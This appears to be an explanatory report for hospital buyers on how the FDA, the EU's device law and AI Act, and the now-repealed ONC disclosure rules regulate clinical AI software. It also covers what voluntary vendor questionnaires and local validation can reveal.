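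The FDA had read "recommendations" in the third criterion to mean several options for a clinician to choose from, so it treated software that gave only one as a device. In January 2026 guidance, the agency relaxed this for cases where only one option is "clinically appropriate". For example, a guideline might name a single vaccine for patients of a certain age with a certain illness. If a program recommends that vaccine and meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it.

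The program is still legally a device, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce its requirements, so the company can sell it without a review unless the policy changes. The company also makes the initial decision about whether only one option is appropriate. If its software relies on an outdated guideline, that decision may be wrong, and the software may give a confident recommendation that no one at the FDA has checked.

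Companies make similar judgements about other products. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors, had said one of its features did not require a premarket submission. A buyer offered software without an FDA number should ask which exclusion or enforcement policy the vendor relies on and why the product qualifies. Buyers cannot rely on the FDA to assess a product it never sees, although health-record certification rules have required some disclosure about predictive tools.

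### Trials and recalls of authorised devices

Devices that the FDA has authorised often have little public evidence of an effect on patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for such evidence for every AI device the agency had authorised by 5 December 2025. They searched the medical database PubMed for each device's name or maker together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also used a program to extract trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summaries, checked the matches by hand and looked for publications from those trials.

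Of the 1,357 devices, 34, or 2.5%, were linked to registered prospective trials. Twelve of the trials had posted results, and 12 had led to a peer-reviewed publication. Only three devices had a trial whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or ability to function. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy or something similar. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and about three-quarters of the trials had fewer than 500 participants.

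The search certainly missed some studies. It could not find companies' unpublished work, some summaries were not available in full, and a trial that began after clearance would not appear in the 510(k) summary. The researchers also did not search systematically for unregistered studies. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found 49 devices with prospectively collected data in a smaller, earlier group. Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only 34 to trials, and they classed four of those as retrospective.

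The title's claim that only three devices were "actually tested" on patient outcomes is therefore too strong, because the search may have missed some. But even if it missed nine such devices for every one it found, the total would be 30, or about 2% of those on the market. A buyer should expect to find no outcome trial for a typical cleared product. The study did not compare AI devices with devices without AI, so it cannot show whether AI devices are less likely to be tested on patient outcomes.

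In *Early recalls and clinical validation gaps in artificial intelligence–enabled medical devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues examined recalls among 950 AI devices. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, about 6% of the devices had been recalled, and nearly half of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Lee and colleagues linked recalls to a lack of clinical validation (tests on patients or patient data).

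That link is a good reason to ask how a device was tested, but it does not prove that more testing would have prevented the faults. People have more chances to notice a problem with a widely used device, and large companies may be better at reporting one. A recall can also be a software correction that leaves the product in use. The 94% of devices without a recall are not necessarily safe, because a hospital may never notice that software has missed a diagnosis.

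Defenders of the 510(k) route can fairly object that clearance was never meant to prove benefit. To clear software that moves scans with signs of a stroke to the top of a radiologist's list, the FDA needs to know how often the software picks the right scans and how quickly. Whether more patients then recover also depends on the hospital's staff and treatments. A large outcome trial for each product would be expensive, and the maker might replace the tested version before the trial ended. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge this last problem, and also that missing public evidence does not necessarily mean poor oversight, since the FDA has monitoring information that it does not publish.

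The objection is right about the law, but it also means a buyer can conclude less from a clearance. A clearance is evidence that an outside body compared the device with an existing one for a stated use, not that patients will do better. Even the narrower question of safety is partly open, because the harm from a missed infection or a false alarm depends on how nurses respond, and the FDA does not review the hospital's staffing.

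Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that the regulator ask for more evidence, in stages. Before clearance, makers would test devices on stored data from varied groups of patients. Around the time of clearance, they would run prospective studies of at least 500 people in ordinary clinical care, and afterwards trials of at least 2,000 people that measured patient outcomes. This would bring the FDA's review closer to what provider groups want, though hospitals would already have begun buying the devices before the outcome trials.

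### Proposals for generative AI

Language models pose another difficulty for the FDA. The maker of conventional software can test it on a fixed set of inputs with known correct outputs and send the agency the results. But users can ask a chatbot almost anything, and it may answer the same question differently each time. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 AI devices, most of which do not use generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. On 18 August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on how it might review devices that use generative AI.

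*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes judging risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, which has four levels: giving information, directing the user towards an action, taking an action under a professional's supervision, and acting autonomously. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. An assistant that summarises a patient's blood results would rank low on the first axis, and one that ordered antibiotics by itself would rank at the top. Both could rank high on the second, because a wrong summary might also lead a doctor to miss a fatal infection. The FDA considers tools for patients potentially riskier than tools for professionals (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

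The FDA models its testing before sale on how doctors qualify, through exams followed by supervised practice. A product would first go through benchmarks of its clinical knowledge, analysis and safety, and then through "clinical confirmation". Lenz writes that for this second stage the maker might test the product on past patients' data, run it in the background of live care, have it talk to actors playing patients, ask clinicians to judge its answers or carry out a prospective study.

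The evaluation would cover the finished product, not just the language model, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Covington explains that the maker would have to carry out the evaluation, and the FDA would review the results. The maker therefore could not rely only on the underlying model's exam score. Even a good result would not be enough to show how the product performs with a particular hospital's patients.

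Device makers whose products run on another company's foundation model, a general-purpose AI model, often do not know how that model was built. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information with the agency and permit device makers to cite it in their applications. The filing would not authorise any medical use of the model, and the device maker would remain responsible for the product. The developer could also change the model after the review, so the FDA asks how device makers might detect and respond to updates.

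Of the changes the FDA is considering, the one that matters most to buyers is accepting more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards (Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). Rare errors may only show up in wide use, and earlier sale would bring useful products to patients sooner. But the first hospitals to buy would take on risks that the FDA had not resolved. Their staff would probably have to help with the monitoring too, since a maker cannot tell whether its product missed an infection without learning what happened to the patient. Lenz, who advises device companies, says the FDA has suggested this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

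The FDA had received more than 500 comments when RAPS published its *GenAI* article about them, and they gave competing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-axis approach but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It also asks the FDA not to apply the word "device" to software outside the legal definition. Provider groups want makers to carry the responsibility, but that would do little for buyers of software outside that definition. Covington points out that the FDA does not say which generative AI functions count as devices, or how much evidence each level of risk would require.

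None of these proposals is binding. The FDA states in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect from makers. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to adopt the ideas. Its work on earlier kinds of AI began with a discussion paper in 2019, and the main guidance came years later. If a vendor now advertises that its chatbot meets the FDA's competency standard, the claim is false, because the FDA has not adopted one.

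## The case for relying on device regulators: the European Union

No agency in the European Union (EU) does the FDA's job of deciding which medical devices may go on sale. A manufacturer declares that its product meets EU law and puts the CE mark on it. For most medical AI, the manufacturer must first get a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees.

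Hospitals still have reasons to rely on this system. A notified body reads test results and design files that customers rarely see, and it audits the manufacturer at least once a year afterwards. EU device law also covers some software that US law does not. For example, the program that suggests blood pressure drugs to a clinic doctor is a medical device in the EU and needs a notified body's certificate, because its maker intends it to guide the treatment of individual patients.

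### How EU law classes software

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. Its Rule 11 classifies most medical software by the harm that decisions based on its output could cause.

| Class | What a decision based on the output could cause | Notified body needed? |
|---|---|---|
| III | Death or irreversible damage to health | Yes |
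| IIb | Serious deterioration in health, or surgery | Yes |
| IIa | Lesser harm, where the software informs diagnosis or treatment | Yes |
| I | All other medical software | Usually not |

Software that monitors the body is Class IIa, or Class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. A separate regulation, the IVDR, covers tests on blood and other samples.

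As the rule is worded, the invented infection alert would be Class III, because a patient may die if nurses rely on it and it misses an infection. Under EU guidance, however, the class also depends on how strongly the output steers the decision, and the company might argue for Class IIb because the alert only prompts a nurse to examine the patient. A buyer should ask which class the company chose and why, because the class affects how closely the notified body checked the device. The notified body must assess the technical documentation of every Class III device, but for most Class IIa and IIb devices it may assess a representative sample of the manufacturer's range, which may not have included the product on offer.

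Some products on sale have had no outside assessment. Under the law that preceded the MDR, companies could place much of their software in Class I and certify it themselves. Some of these products may stay on the market until the end of 2028, provided their makers applied in time for an MDR certificate and have not significantly changed the design or purpose. A buyer can check the label for a four-digit number beside the letters "CE", which identifies the notified body. If there is no number, no notified body has assessed the product.

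### What a clinical evaluation contains

Every manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation, even for a Class I device. The company first writes a plan that sets out the intended purpose, the patients and the claimed benefits. It then gathers clinical data from published studies, its own tests or an equivalent device, judges their quality, and runs new studies to fill any gaps. It explains in a report why the benefits outweigh the risks, and must keep collecting data and updating the report while the product is in use.

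EU guidance divides the evidence for software into three parts. For the infection alert, the company would have to show that the heart rates, temperatures and blood results the alert uses are associated with infection, that the software reads and processes those data correctly, and that the alerts pick out infected patients among adults on general wards, the group the product is sold for.

A company can often supply all of this from stored records. The MDR normally requires a clinical investigation (a study in patients) only for implants and Class III devices, and it allows exceptions even for these. The company also does not have to show that fewer patients die, because the MDR counts a better diagnosis as a clinical benefit in itself.

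A hospital that sees a valid certificate can infer that the manufacturer runs a quality system, that it has gathered evidence for a stated purpose, and that an outside body has checked at least a sample of its work. The hospital can't infer that the product is better than a rival, or that the evidence came from patients like its own.

### Which documents a buyer can get

| Document | What it contains | Access |
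|---|---|---|
| Declaration of conformity | The product, its class and the laws the manufacturer says it meets | Vendor can supply it |
| Notified body's certificate | The devices covered, any conditions and the expiry date | Vendor can supply it |
| Instructions for use | Intended purpose, patients, warnings and limits | Comes with the product |
| Summary of safety and clinical performance | The main clinical evidence | Public, but only for implants and Class III |
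| Clinical evaluation report | All the clinical data and the company's assessment of them | Confidential |
| Technical documentation and the notified body's report on it | Design, test results and the assessor's findings | Confidential |

The confidential documents would best answer a hospital's questions. A vendor is free to show them to a customer under a confidentiality agreement, and a buyer has the most leverage to ask for them before it signs the purchase contract. For the alert, the most useful part would be the clinical evaluation's account of where the test patients came from and how many had an infection.

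The EU also has a public device database, EUDAMED, but its coverage has been incomplete. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* searched it for 14 certified Class IIb products that analyse medical images. Those without an entry included products from Siemens Healthineers, Annalise.AI and Delft Imaging Systems, whose product had been on sale since 2014. Registration was voluntary at the time of the search and became compulsory in stages from May 2026, so a missing entry is now a better reason to question a vendor.

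### Published evidence behind CE-marked products

Because clinical evaluation reports are confidential, researchers have counted published studies instead. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, listed 100 CE-marked AI products from 54 vendors and searched the literature for each. They found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of the products.

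*Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same main title, repeated the exercise for 173 products, using papers published up to March 2023. The share of products with peer-reviewed evidence had risen from 36% to 66%, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI. But the market had also grown, so about 59 products still had no such evidence, only slightly fewer than the 64 in the first count.

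Both teams graded the evidence on a scale that runs from technical quality and diagnostic accuracy, through effects on doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes, to costs and benefits to society. According to OwnYourAI's summary, the evidence still focuses on the lower levels. A product can therefore count among the 66% because of a single accuracy study, which might cover an older version.

A narrower review from 2026 gives a similar picture. It covered 16 CE-marked products for lung cancer screening with CT scans, and six had no published peer-reviewed evidence, as Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports. Fourteen helped to detect both solid and non-solid nodules, but none could detect cystic lesions or those inside the airways. A clinic that took the mark as a sign that a product covered the whole task of screening would be wrong about all 16. Antonissen, who also worked on this review, and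 colleagues wrote that the shortage of high-level clinical evidence makes it harder to put AI into screening guidelines, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Can CE-marked AI software support lung cancer screening?*

A product without a published study may have good unpublished data, and the notified body may have read them. EU law does not require a manufacturer to publish. These counts measure the evidence a buyer can check for itself, and about a third of the radiology products had none.

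### What the AI Act will add

The EU's AI Act covers AI in every sector and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, medical AI is high-risk if device law requires a third party to assess the product and the AI is either a medical device itself or a safety component of one. Most medical AI needs such an assessment from a notified body, so most of it is high-risk. Devices that a company may certify itself, such as many in Class I, can fall outside the high-risk group.

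The Act calls the company that supplies the system the provider. If the infection alert were subject to these duties, its provider would have to:

- train and test it on data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, take account of the setting where hospitals will use it, and look for biases;
- state its accuracy in the instructions for use, along with known circumstances that could reduce it and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients;
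- design it so that staff can understand its limits, disregard an alert and stop the system;
- keep its accuracy at an appropriate level throughout its life; and
- build in automatic logs, so that investigators can trace what the system did.

The requirement on instructions may help buyers most, because it would put accuracy figures in a document every customer receives. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy, so a provider could comply by stating a mediocre figure, and the hospital would have to decide whether that was good enough for its wards.

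A hospital that uses the system is a "deployer" and has duties of its own. It must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to overrule the software. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system's performance and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A hospital buying a high-risk product therefore needs staff time for this work as well as a licence.

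### The postponement to August 2028

None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act to delay their start for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing products were late. The regulation kept medical devices under both laws.

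Some products will be exempt from the duties even after that date. According to the law firm Cooley, a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline may keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. A clinic that buys in 2029 could therefore receive an older design to which the duties have never applied. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A public hospital should therefore ask its lawyers whether it counts as a public authority.

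The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI feature that only makes a scanner more convenient to use no longer makes the scanner high-risk, unless a failure of that feature would endanger someone. Where device law already gives equivalent protection, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can set aside the overlapping AI Act requirement. Until it does, manufacturers will have to satisfy both laws.

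### One law or two

Device manufacturers wanted a single set of rules, with the AI requirements written into device law. Their trade association, MedTech Europe, argues in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that the MDR and IVDR already set rigorous requirements for safety and performance. It says a second set of duties adds complexity and paperwork without raising the standard, and could delay patients' access to new technology. The European Parliament agreed with the manufacturers, but the Council, which represents the member states' governments, insisted on keeping both laws and prevailed. Machinery makers got an exemption, which MedTech Europe attributes to pressure from Germany.

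Those who kept both laws wanted people to have the same protection whatever product the AI is in. The recitals to the amending regulation describe the AI Act as common rules to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and permit exceptions only where a sector's own law protects people equally well. Hospitals have a further reason to care, because the MDR mainly covers manufacturers and places few duties on the organisations that use devices. A transfer that copied only the providers' duties would leave out the AI Act's rules on oversight and monitoring by deployers.

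Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, thinks the choice matters less than either camp suggests. It says that under a single route, legislators would have moved the same requirements into device law, and that a notified body would check everything in one combined assessment either way. If that is right, manufacturers overstate the burden of two laws. But it is right only if every requirement is transferred, which nobody can judge before seeing the final text.

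Team-NB is more worried about who will do the assessments. Notified bodies for medical devices may need a new designation under the AI Act, and Team-NB expects the designation process to begin in early 2027 at best. That would leave about a year and a half for the bodies to be designated and then assess every high-risk device. Team-NB predicts bottlenecks towards the deadline and "a failed implementation" for medical devices if policy does not change.

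The amending regulation eases this. A notified body can apply once for designation under both laws where device law provides for it, and existing device bodies may assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. But that period ends in late January 2028, six months before the duties begin. A body still waiting for its designation then would have to stop assessing high-risk AI just as demand peaked, and new products or updates might reach hospitals late.

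### The proposal to revise device law

The debate over a single route now centers on a separate reform of the MDR and IVDR, which the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025. According to Taylor Wessing, the proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI, and the AI Act would apply only to a limited extent. Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, lists other changes, including looser classification of certain devices and an end to fixed five-year recertification. If software moved down to Class I, it could lose its outside assessment and therefore its high-risk status under the AI Act.

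The Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On 8 December 2026, EU health ministers adopted the Council's negotiating position, as Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026) reports. The Parliament and Council must still agree on a final text.

The most persistent critic has been the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV inspection companies. Its *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned against taking medical devices out of the AI Act, and its *Medizinprodukte* objected that the ministers' position would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. The association would prefer lighter, cheaper inspections for manufacturers with a proven record. Some TÜV companies are notified bodies and earn fees from these checks, just as MedTech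 Europe's members would save money on a single route. The warning still deserves attention, because a buyer who relies on the CE mark is relying on those checks.

### Buying before August 2028

Until the AI Act's new duties start, a CE mark on medical AI is evidence of compliance with device law. A product with the mark has a legally responsible manufacturer and a stated purpose that the buyer can compare with the sales material. If a four-digit number accompanies the mark, an outside assessor was also involved. The mark does not show that the company met the AI Act's standards for training data and logging. Compensation for injuries caused by the product depends separately on contracts and the EU Product Liability Directive.

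A vendor may say that its product already complies with the AI Act. This could be true, because notified bodies can carry out some assessments early. The buyer should ask which body assessed the product, and which version. If no notified body has assessed it, the claim is the vendor's own opinion.

A hospital signing a five-year contract in 2027 also cannot assume that it will get the missing information under the AI Act partway through, because the product may be exempt as a model already on the market, or the reform may change the rules first. The hospital can instead write the main items into the contract: accuracy figures with a description of the test population, results for the patient groups it treats, access to the logs, and notice of any design change that would make the new duties apply.

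## The case for requiring vendors to disclose

European hospitals may have to wait until 2028 for accuracy figures and test details that vendors already have. Those who favour disclosure would make every vendor answer the same written questions and leave the judgement to the buyer. If three companies offer an infection alert, a hospital could then compare their answers. One may have tested its product at five outside hospitals, and another only at the hospital that supplied its training data. If the third leaves the answer blank, the hospital will notice an omission it could easily have missed in a sales brochure.

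Sometimes a buyer needs only one disclosed fact to ask the right question. In a letter defending disclosure, the California Department of Justice (2026) cites a 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. American hospitals and insurers were using an algorithm to identify patients who needed extra care, and it was far less likely to pick Black patients. The algorithm used the cost of care as a measure of medical need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care tended to cost less even when they were just as ill. A buyer who knew that the score was based on cost could have asked about this problem before signing, without seeing any code.

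### The 31 source attributes

The United States has required this kind of disclosure for one group of products. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies electronic health-record systems. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all non-federal acute-care hospitals in the country use certified systems. In January 2024, ONC finalised a rule, HTI-1, that covered "decision support interventions" (DSIs), which include software that learns patterns from data to make predictions or recommendations. ONC's *DSI Resource Guide* (2024) describes the requirements as a response to the spread of such algorithms in health care.

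From January 2025, a company that supplied a predictive tool with its certified record system had to give users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. ONC also calls the set a model card. The attributes can be grouped by what they let a buyer check.

| What a buyer could check | Number | What the developer had to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Who is behind the tool and what it produces | 4 | The developer, who funded development, and what the output means |
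| Whether the tool suits the planned use | 6 | Intended patients, users and role in decisions; known risks and uses to avoid |
| Whether the training data resemble the buyer's patients | 4 | Who was included, their demographics, and which personal characteristics the model uses |
| Whether the developer tried to prevent unfair results | 2 | Its approach to fairness and to reducing bias |
| How well the tool performed, and where | 9 | External tests, who ran them, results by data source, and studies of patient outcomes |
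| Whether anyone will notice if it gets worse | 6 | Monitoring, results on local data, and the schedule for updates and corrections |

The rule had a large gap because it let developers state that information was not available for 11 of the attributes. These included seven of the nine on performance, covering everything about external validation and effects on patients. The two performance results that developers had to report came from data with the same source as the training data, which amounts to internal validation. A developer could therefore comply without ever testing its product at another hospital, though it had to disclose this, which most sales material does not do.

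Coverage also depended on who supplied the tool. The duty extended to another company's product if the record company had explicitly offered it to customers, according to ONC's *Decision support interventions*. A record company that supplied no tools had to provide the fields but did not have to fill them in, according to ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024). If a hospital bought the invented infection alert directly from its maker and did its own work to connect it to the record system, the hospital might find 31 empty fields and have no legal right to the missing information.

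### Why the government ended the requirement

ONC published a new rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. Most of it takes effect on 28 December 2026, and a few provisions take effect on 1 January, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. Developers' duties to disclose the attributes and to manage their tools' risks end on 28 December, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

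HTI-5 removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). ONC had proposed removing 34. It significantly scaled back its plans after the proposal, according to *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification* (Landi, 2026), but the final rule still removed the AI disclosure requirements.

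Cost was one reason. ONC argues in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that developers freed from unnecessary requirements will have more time for what their customers need. It also expects more companies to enter the market, which would give hospitals more choice. The government estimates total savings of $1.55 billion, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). That total covers the whole rule, so it does not show how much the AI disclosures cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents health-record vendors, welcomed several of the changes but was still evaluating the rule and did not mention the attributes.

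ONC also argued that hardly anyone used the information. It wrote in its proposal that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to do so, and that it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened an attribute. A year earlier, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) had encouraged clinicians to tell their leaders and record suppliers, "show me the source attributes!" The lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that nobody looked, because the requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to remove it, and hospitals and their suppliers have little reason to publish how often staff open the attributes.

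Opponents replied that ONC had looked for the wrong readers. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some named hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams as the real audience. An AI committee needs a description of training data when it decides whether to switch a tool on, though a nurse on shift has no use for one. The committee can later compare the tool's performance with what the vendor promised.

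The California Department of Justice supports this reply with its inquiry into hospitals' use of algorithms, opened in August 2022. Many hospitals reported that they relied on vendors' own assessments that their tools were ethical and unbiased, and that vendors treated important details as proprietary. These answers are good evidence that hospitals lacked information, but not that the attributes supplied it, because the inquiry began more than two years before the requirement took effect. The letter also cites a survey in which about 90% of respondents rated AI transparency as important. The respondents were members of the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies that promotes model cards, and people may rate information as important without reading it.

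Neither side has shown that hospitals with access to the attributes chose better products. ONC pointed to the lack of such research, and California's letter contains none.

ONC's weakest argument is that the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care already cover the safety of algorithms. The FDA does not review software outside device law, such as the program that suggests blood pressure drugs. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs. In 2024, ONC presented its decision-support requirements as a way to help hospitals do this. Hospitals still have to make these efforts, but vendors no longer have to give them the information.

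Electronic health record companies complained, more fairly, that rivals selling similar AI outside certified systems had no such duty to disclose. That complaint supports extending the duty as much as ending it, but ONC could not have extended it through a programme that covers only companies seeking certification.

Some defenders of the attributes expect too much of them. Nonalgorithmic compares their removal with WISeR, a pilot in six states in which AI vendors help Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases and reversed more than half of the AI's refusals. The vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denied treatment, and the essay presents this as the kind of fact the label existed to reveal. But the funding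 attribute covered who paid for a tool's development, not how customers pay for its use, and a vendor could not have disclosed the reversal rate before the pilot began.

### Voluntary replacements

Without the federal requirement, a hospital can still ask for the same 31 facts and write them into the contract. It can also use one of the longer questionnaires that health organisations have written.

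The Health AI Partnership, a network coordinated from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, published its AI Vendor Disclosure Framework in *NEJM AI*. Healthcare Innovation's *Collaborative Develops AI Vendor Disclosure Framework* lists the five areas it covers: what the system does and for whom, how it performs, how the vendor handles data, what installation requires, and what support the vendor will provide afterwards. Mark Sendak, who helped develop the framework, considers a model card useful to front-line clinicians but not enough to base a purchase on. He says the health systems involved were already writing their own assessments because vendors gave them too little information. Sendak also co-founded a company that runs a marketplace for health-care AI, so he has a commercial interest in how hospitals choose products.

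If Sendak is right, ONC's opponents were defending a document that gave too little information to the readers they had in mind. The 31 attributes did not cover price, the work of connecting a tool to other systems, or what happens to patients' data.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide*, published in April 2026, goes much further. It has seven questions for the hospital's own staff, including whether they could solve the problem without AI. Another 25 apply to any software vendor, and 69 are specific to AI.

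| | Source attributes | Health AI Partnership | Health Sector Coordinating Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 31 items | Five areas | 94 questions for vendors |
| Performance | Nine items, seven of which could be "not available" | Performance measures, biases and risks | Questions on testing, bias and drift; one asks directly for clinical study results |
| Privacy and security | Not covered | Covered | Covered in most detail |
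| Installation and support | Not covered | Covered, with total cost | Covered |
| Duty to answer | Suppliers of certified records, until 28 December 2026 | None | None |

The council's guide comes from its cybersecurity group, which explains its emphasis. The guide will be more useful than the federal attributes to a hospital worried about stolen records or about a supplier training models on its patients' data, but a hospital that mainly wants to know how many infections an alert misses will have to search for the relevant questions. The questions about deleting data after the contract ends and about who owns the data appear in both vendor lists.

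The guide tells hospitals to ask more about riskier products, but its risk levels overlap. It rates decision support as "medium" impact if clinicians make the final decision, and predictive models that influence treatment planning as "high". The infection alert fits both descriptions, so two careful hospitals could ask its maker for different amounts of evidence.

Voluntary forms also lose much of the benefit of disclosure. Vendors can decline to answer, and if each hospital picks or adapts its own form, the answers are harder to compare. Many of the council's questions ask a vendor to "describe" or "explain" a process, which it can do at length without reporting any results.

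### What vendors wrote on a voluntary form

The GovAI Coalition, which American state and local governments set up in 2023, offers a voluntary AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. More than 300 public organisations have used it. Kuehnert and colleagues read 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored each FactSheet on a three-point scale for how much it disclosed.

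The vendors were most open about what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score for training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, although 18 of them mentioned a measure such as accuracy. None of the reported evaluations used publicly available data, so an outsider could not repeat them. One vendor answered the question about performance with a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which does not show whether the reports were correct.

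A buyer can learn very little from even a complete form. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that vendors have filled in the fields, and leave each government to judge the answers.

The study by Kuehnert and colleagues is strong evidence against relying on voluntary, public forms with open questions. It is weaker evidence against a requirement like HTI-1, which required vendors to disclose specific items to a system's users rather than to the public. Kuehnert and colleagues suspect that mandatory self-reporting has similar problems, but leave the question to future research. Their sample also came from vendors to local government, and a company selling clinical software may have more test results to report.

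### Why vendors held back

The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable register, so vendors had reason to treat them as advertising. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Some buyers encouraged this. A finance specialist at a city agency, for example, cared only whether the AI solved the problem, not how it worked.

Vendors also worried about competitors. American public records laws let anyone request documents a government holds, and one vendor feared a rival would use them to get its answers. Another did not want to describe its methods because "that's our edge". Small companies, which often have no legal department, felt this risk most.

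In other cases, the vendor did not have the answer. Like the device makers that apply to the FDA, many of these vendors build on another company's model and have never seen its training data.

Commercial secrecy is a reasonable ground for withholding prompts or details of how a company adapted a model, but a much weaker one for withholding test results. A rival would learn almost nothing about how to build an infection alert from finding out that one missed 30 of 300 cases at four hospitals. But the rival's sales staff could use the figure against the vendor, so the vendor may be more willing to share it in private. A private hospital can promise confidentiality, but public records laws may prevent a public agency from doing so.

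Trust can also help vendors answer honestly. An official told Kuehnert and colleagues that one vendor gave an imperfect but honest answer because it knew the agency was not trying to catch it out. The researchers therefore recommend using the form to start a conversation and advise against basing a technical evaluation on it.

### Making a vague answer testable

The American Medical Association's guide for physicians gives follow-up questions for each topic, partly to test how open a vendor is. A good follow-up asks for the facts that would let someone else check the claim. Take the answer on one FactSheet, "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". It does not identify the version, the number of questions, where they came from or who decided which responses were accurate. If the product is a chatbot that answers residents' questions about public services, a city could reply:

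Buyers should require vendors to disclose which version they tested, how many questions they used, who wrote the questions, who marked the answers, and what counted as correct. Vendors should also report how many of the wrong answers could have caused a resident to lose money or a benefit, and they should hand over the questions and the marks.

Suppose the vendor says its own staff wrote 50 questions and marked the chatbot's answers, and 45 were right. The 95% confidence interval is about 78% to 97%, so the chatbot might be wrong more than one time in five, even on questions like these. If it had instead got 900 right out of 1,000 questions from residents of three other cities, the interval would be about 88% to 92%, and the questions would be closer to the ones this city's residents ask.

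The city can now check the claim by asking the same version 200 of its own residents' questions and marking the answers by the same standard. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time on such questions, it has only about a 2% chance of getting 170 or fewer right. A score that low would be good evidence that the vendor's figure doesn't hold in this city.

Buyers need evidence that a vendor's safeguards work. One vendor wrote that it managed algorithmic bias through "a mandatory human review process". A buyer could ask how many outputs the reviewers checked in the past three months, how many they changed, and whether they changed more for some groups of people than for others. If the vendor has no such counts, the buyer has no evidence that the review catches anything.

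## The case for testing every product on site

Even a vendor that answers every question can report only how its product performed with other organisations' patients. Those who favour testing on site say a buyer needs its own results because accuracy depends on who the patients are, how staff record their care and how they respond to alerts, as well as on the software.

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that hospitals should test a model before every installation and regularly afterwards. Many models use information about how a hospital works as well as about the patient's body. Suppose one hospital measures lactate, a sign of severe infection, in every emergency patient, while another measures it only when a doctor is already worried. At the second hospital, the fact that a patient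 was tested predicts infection, and a model trained there will learn to rely on it. Youssef and colleagues write that if a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible.

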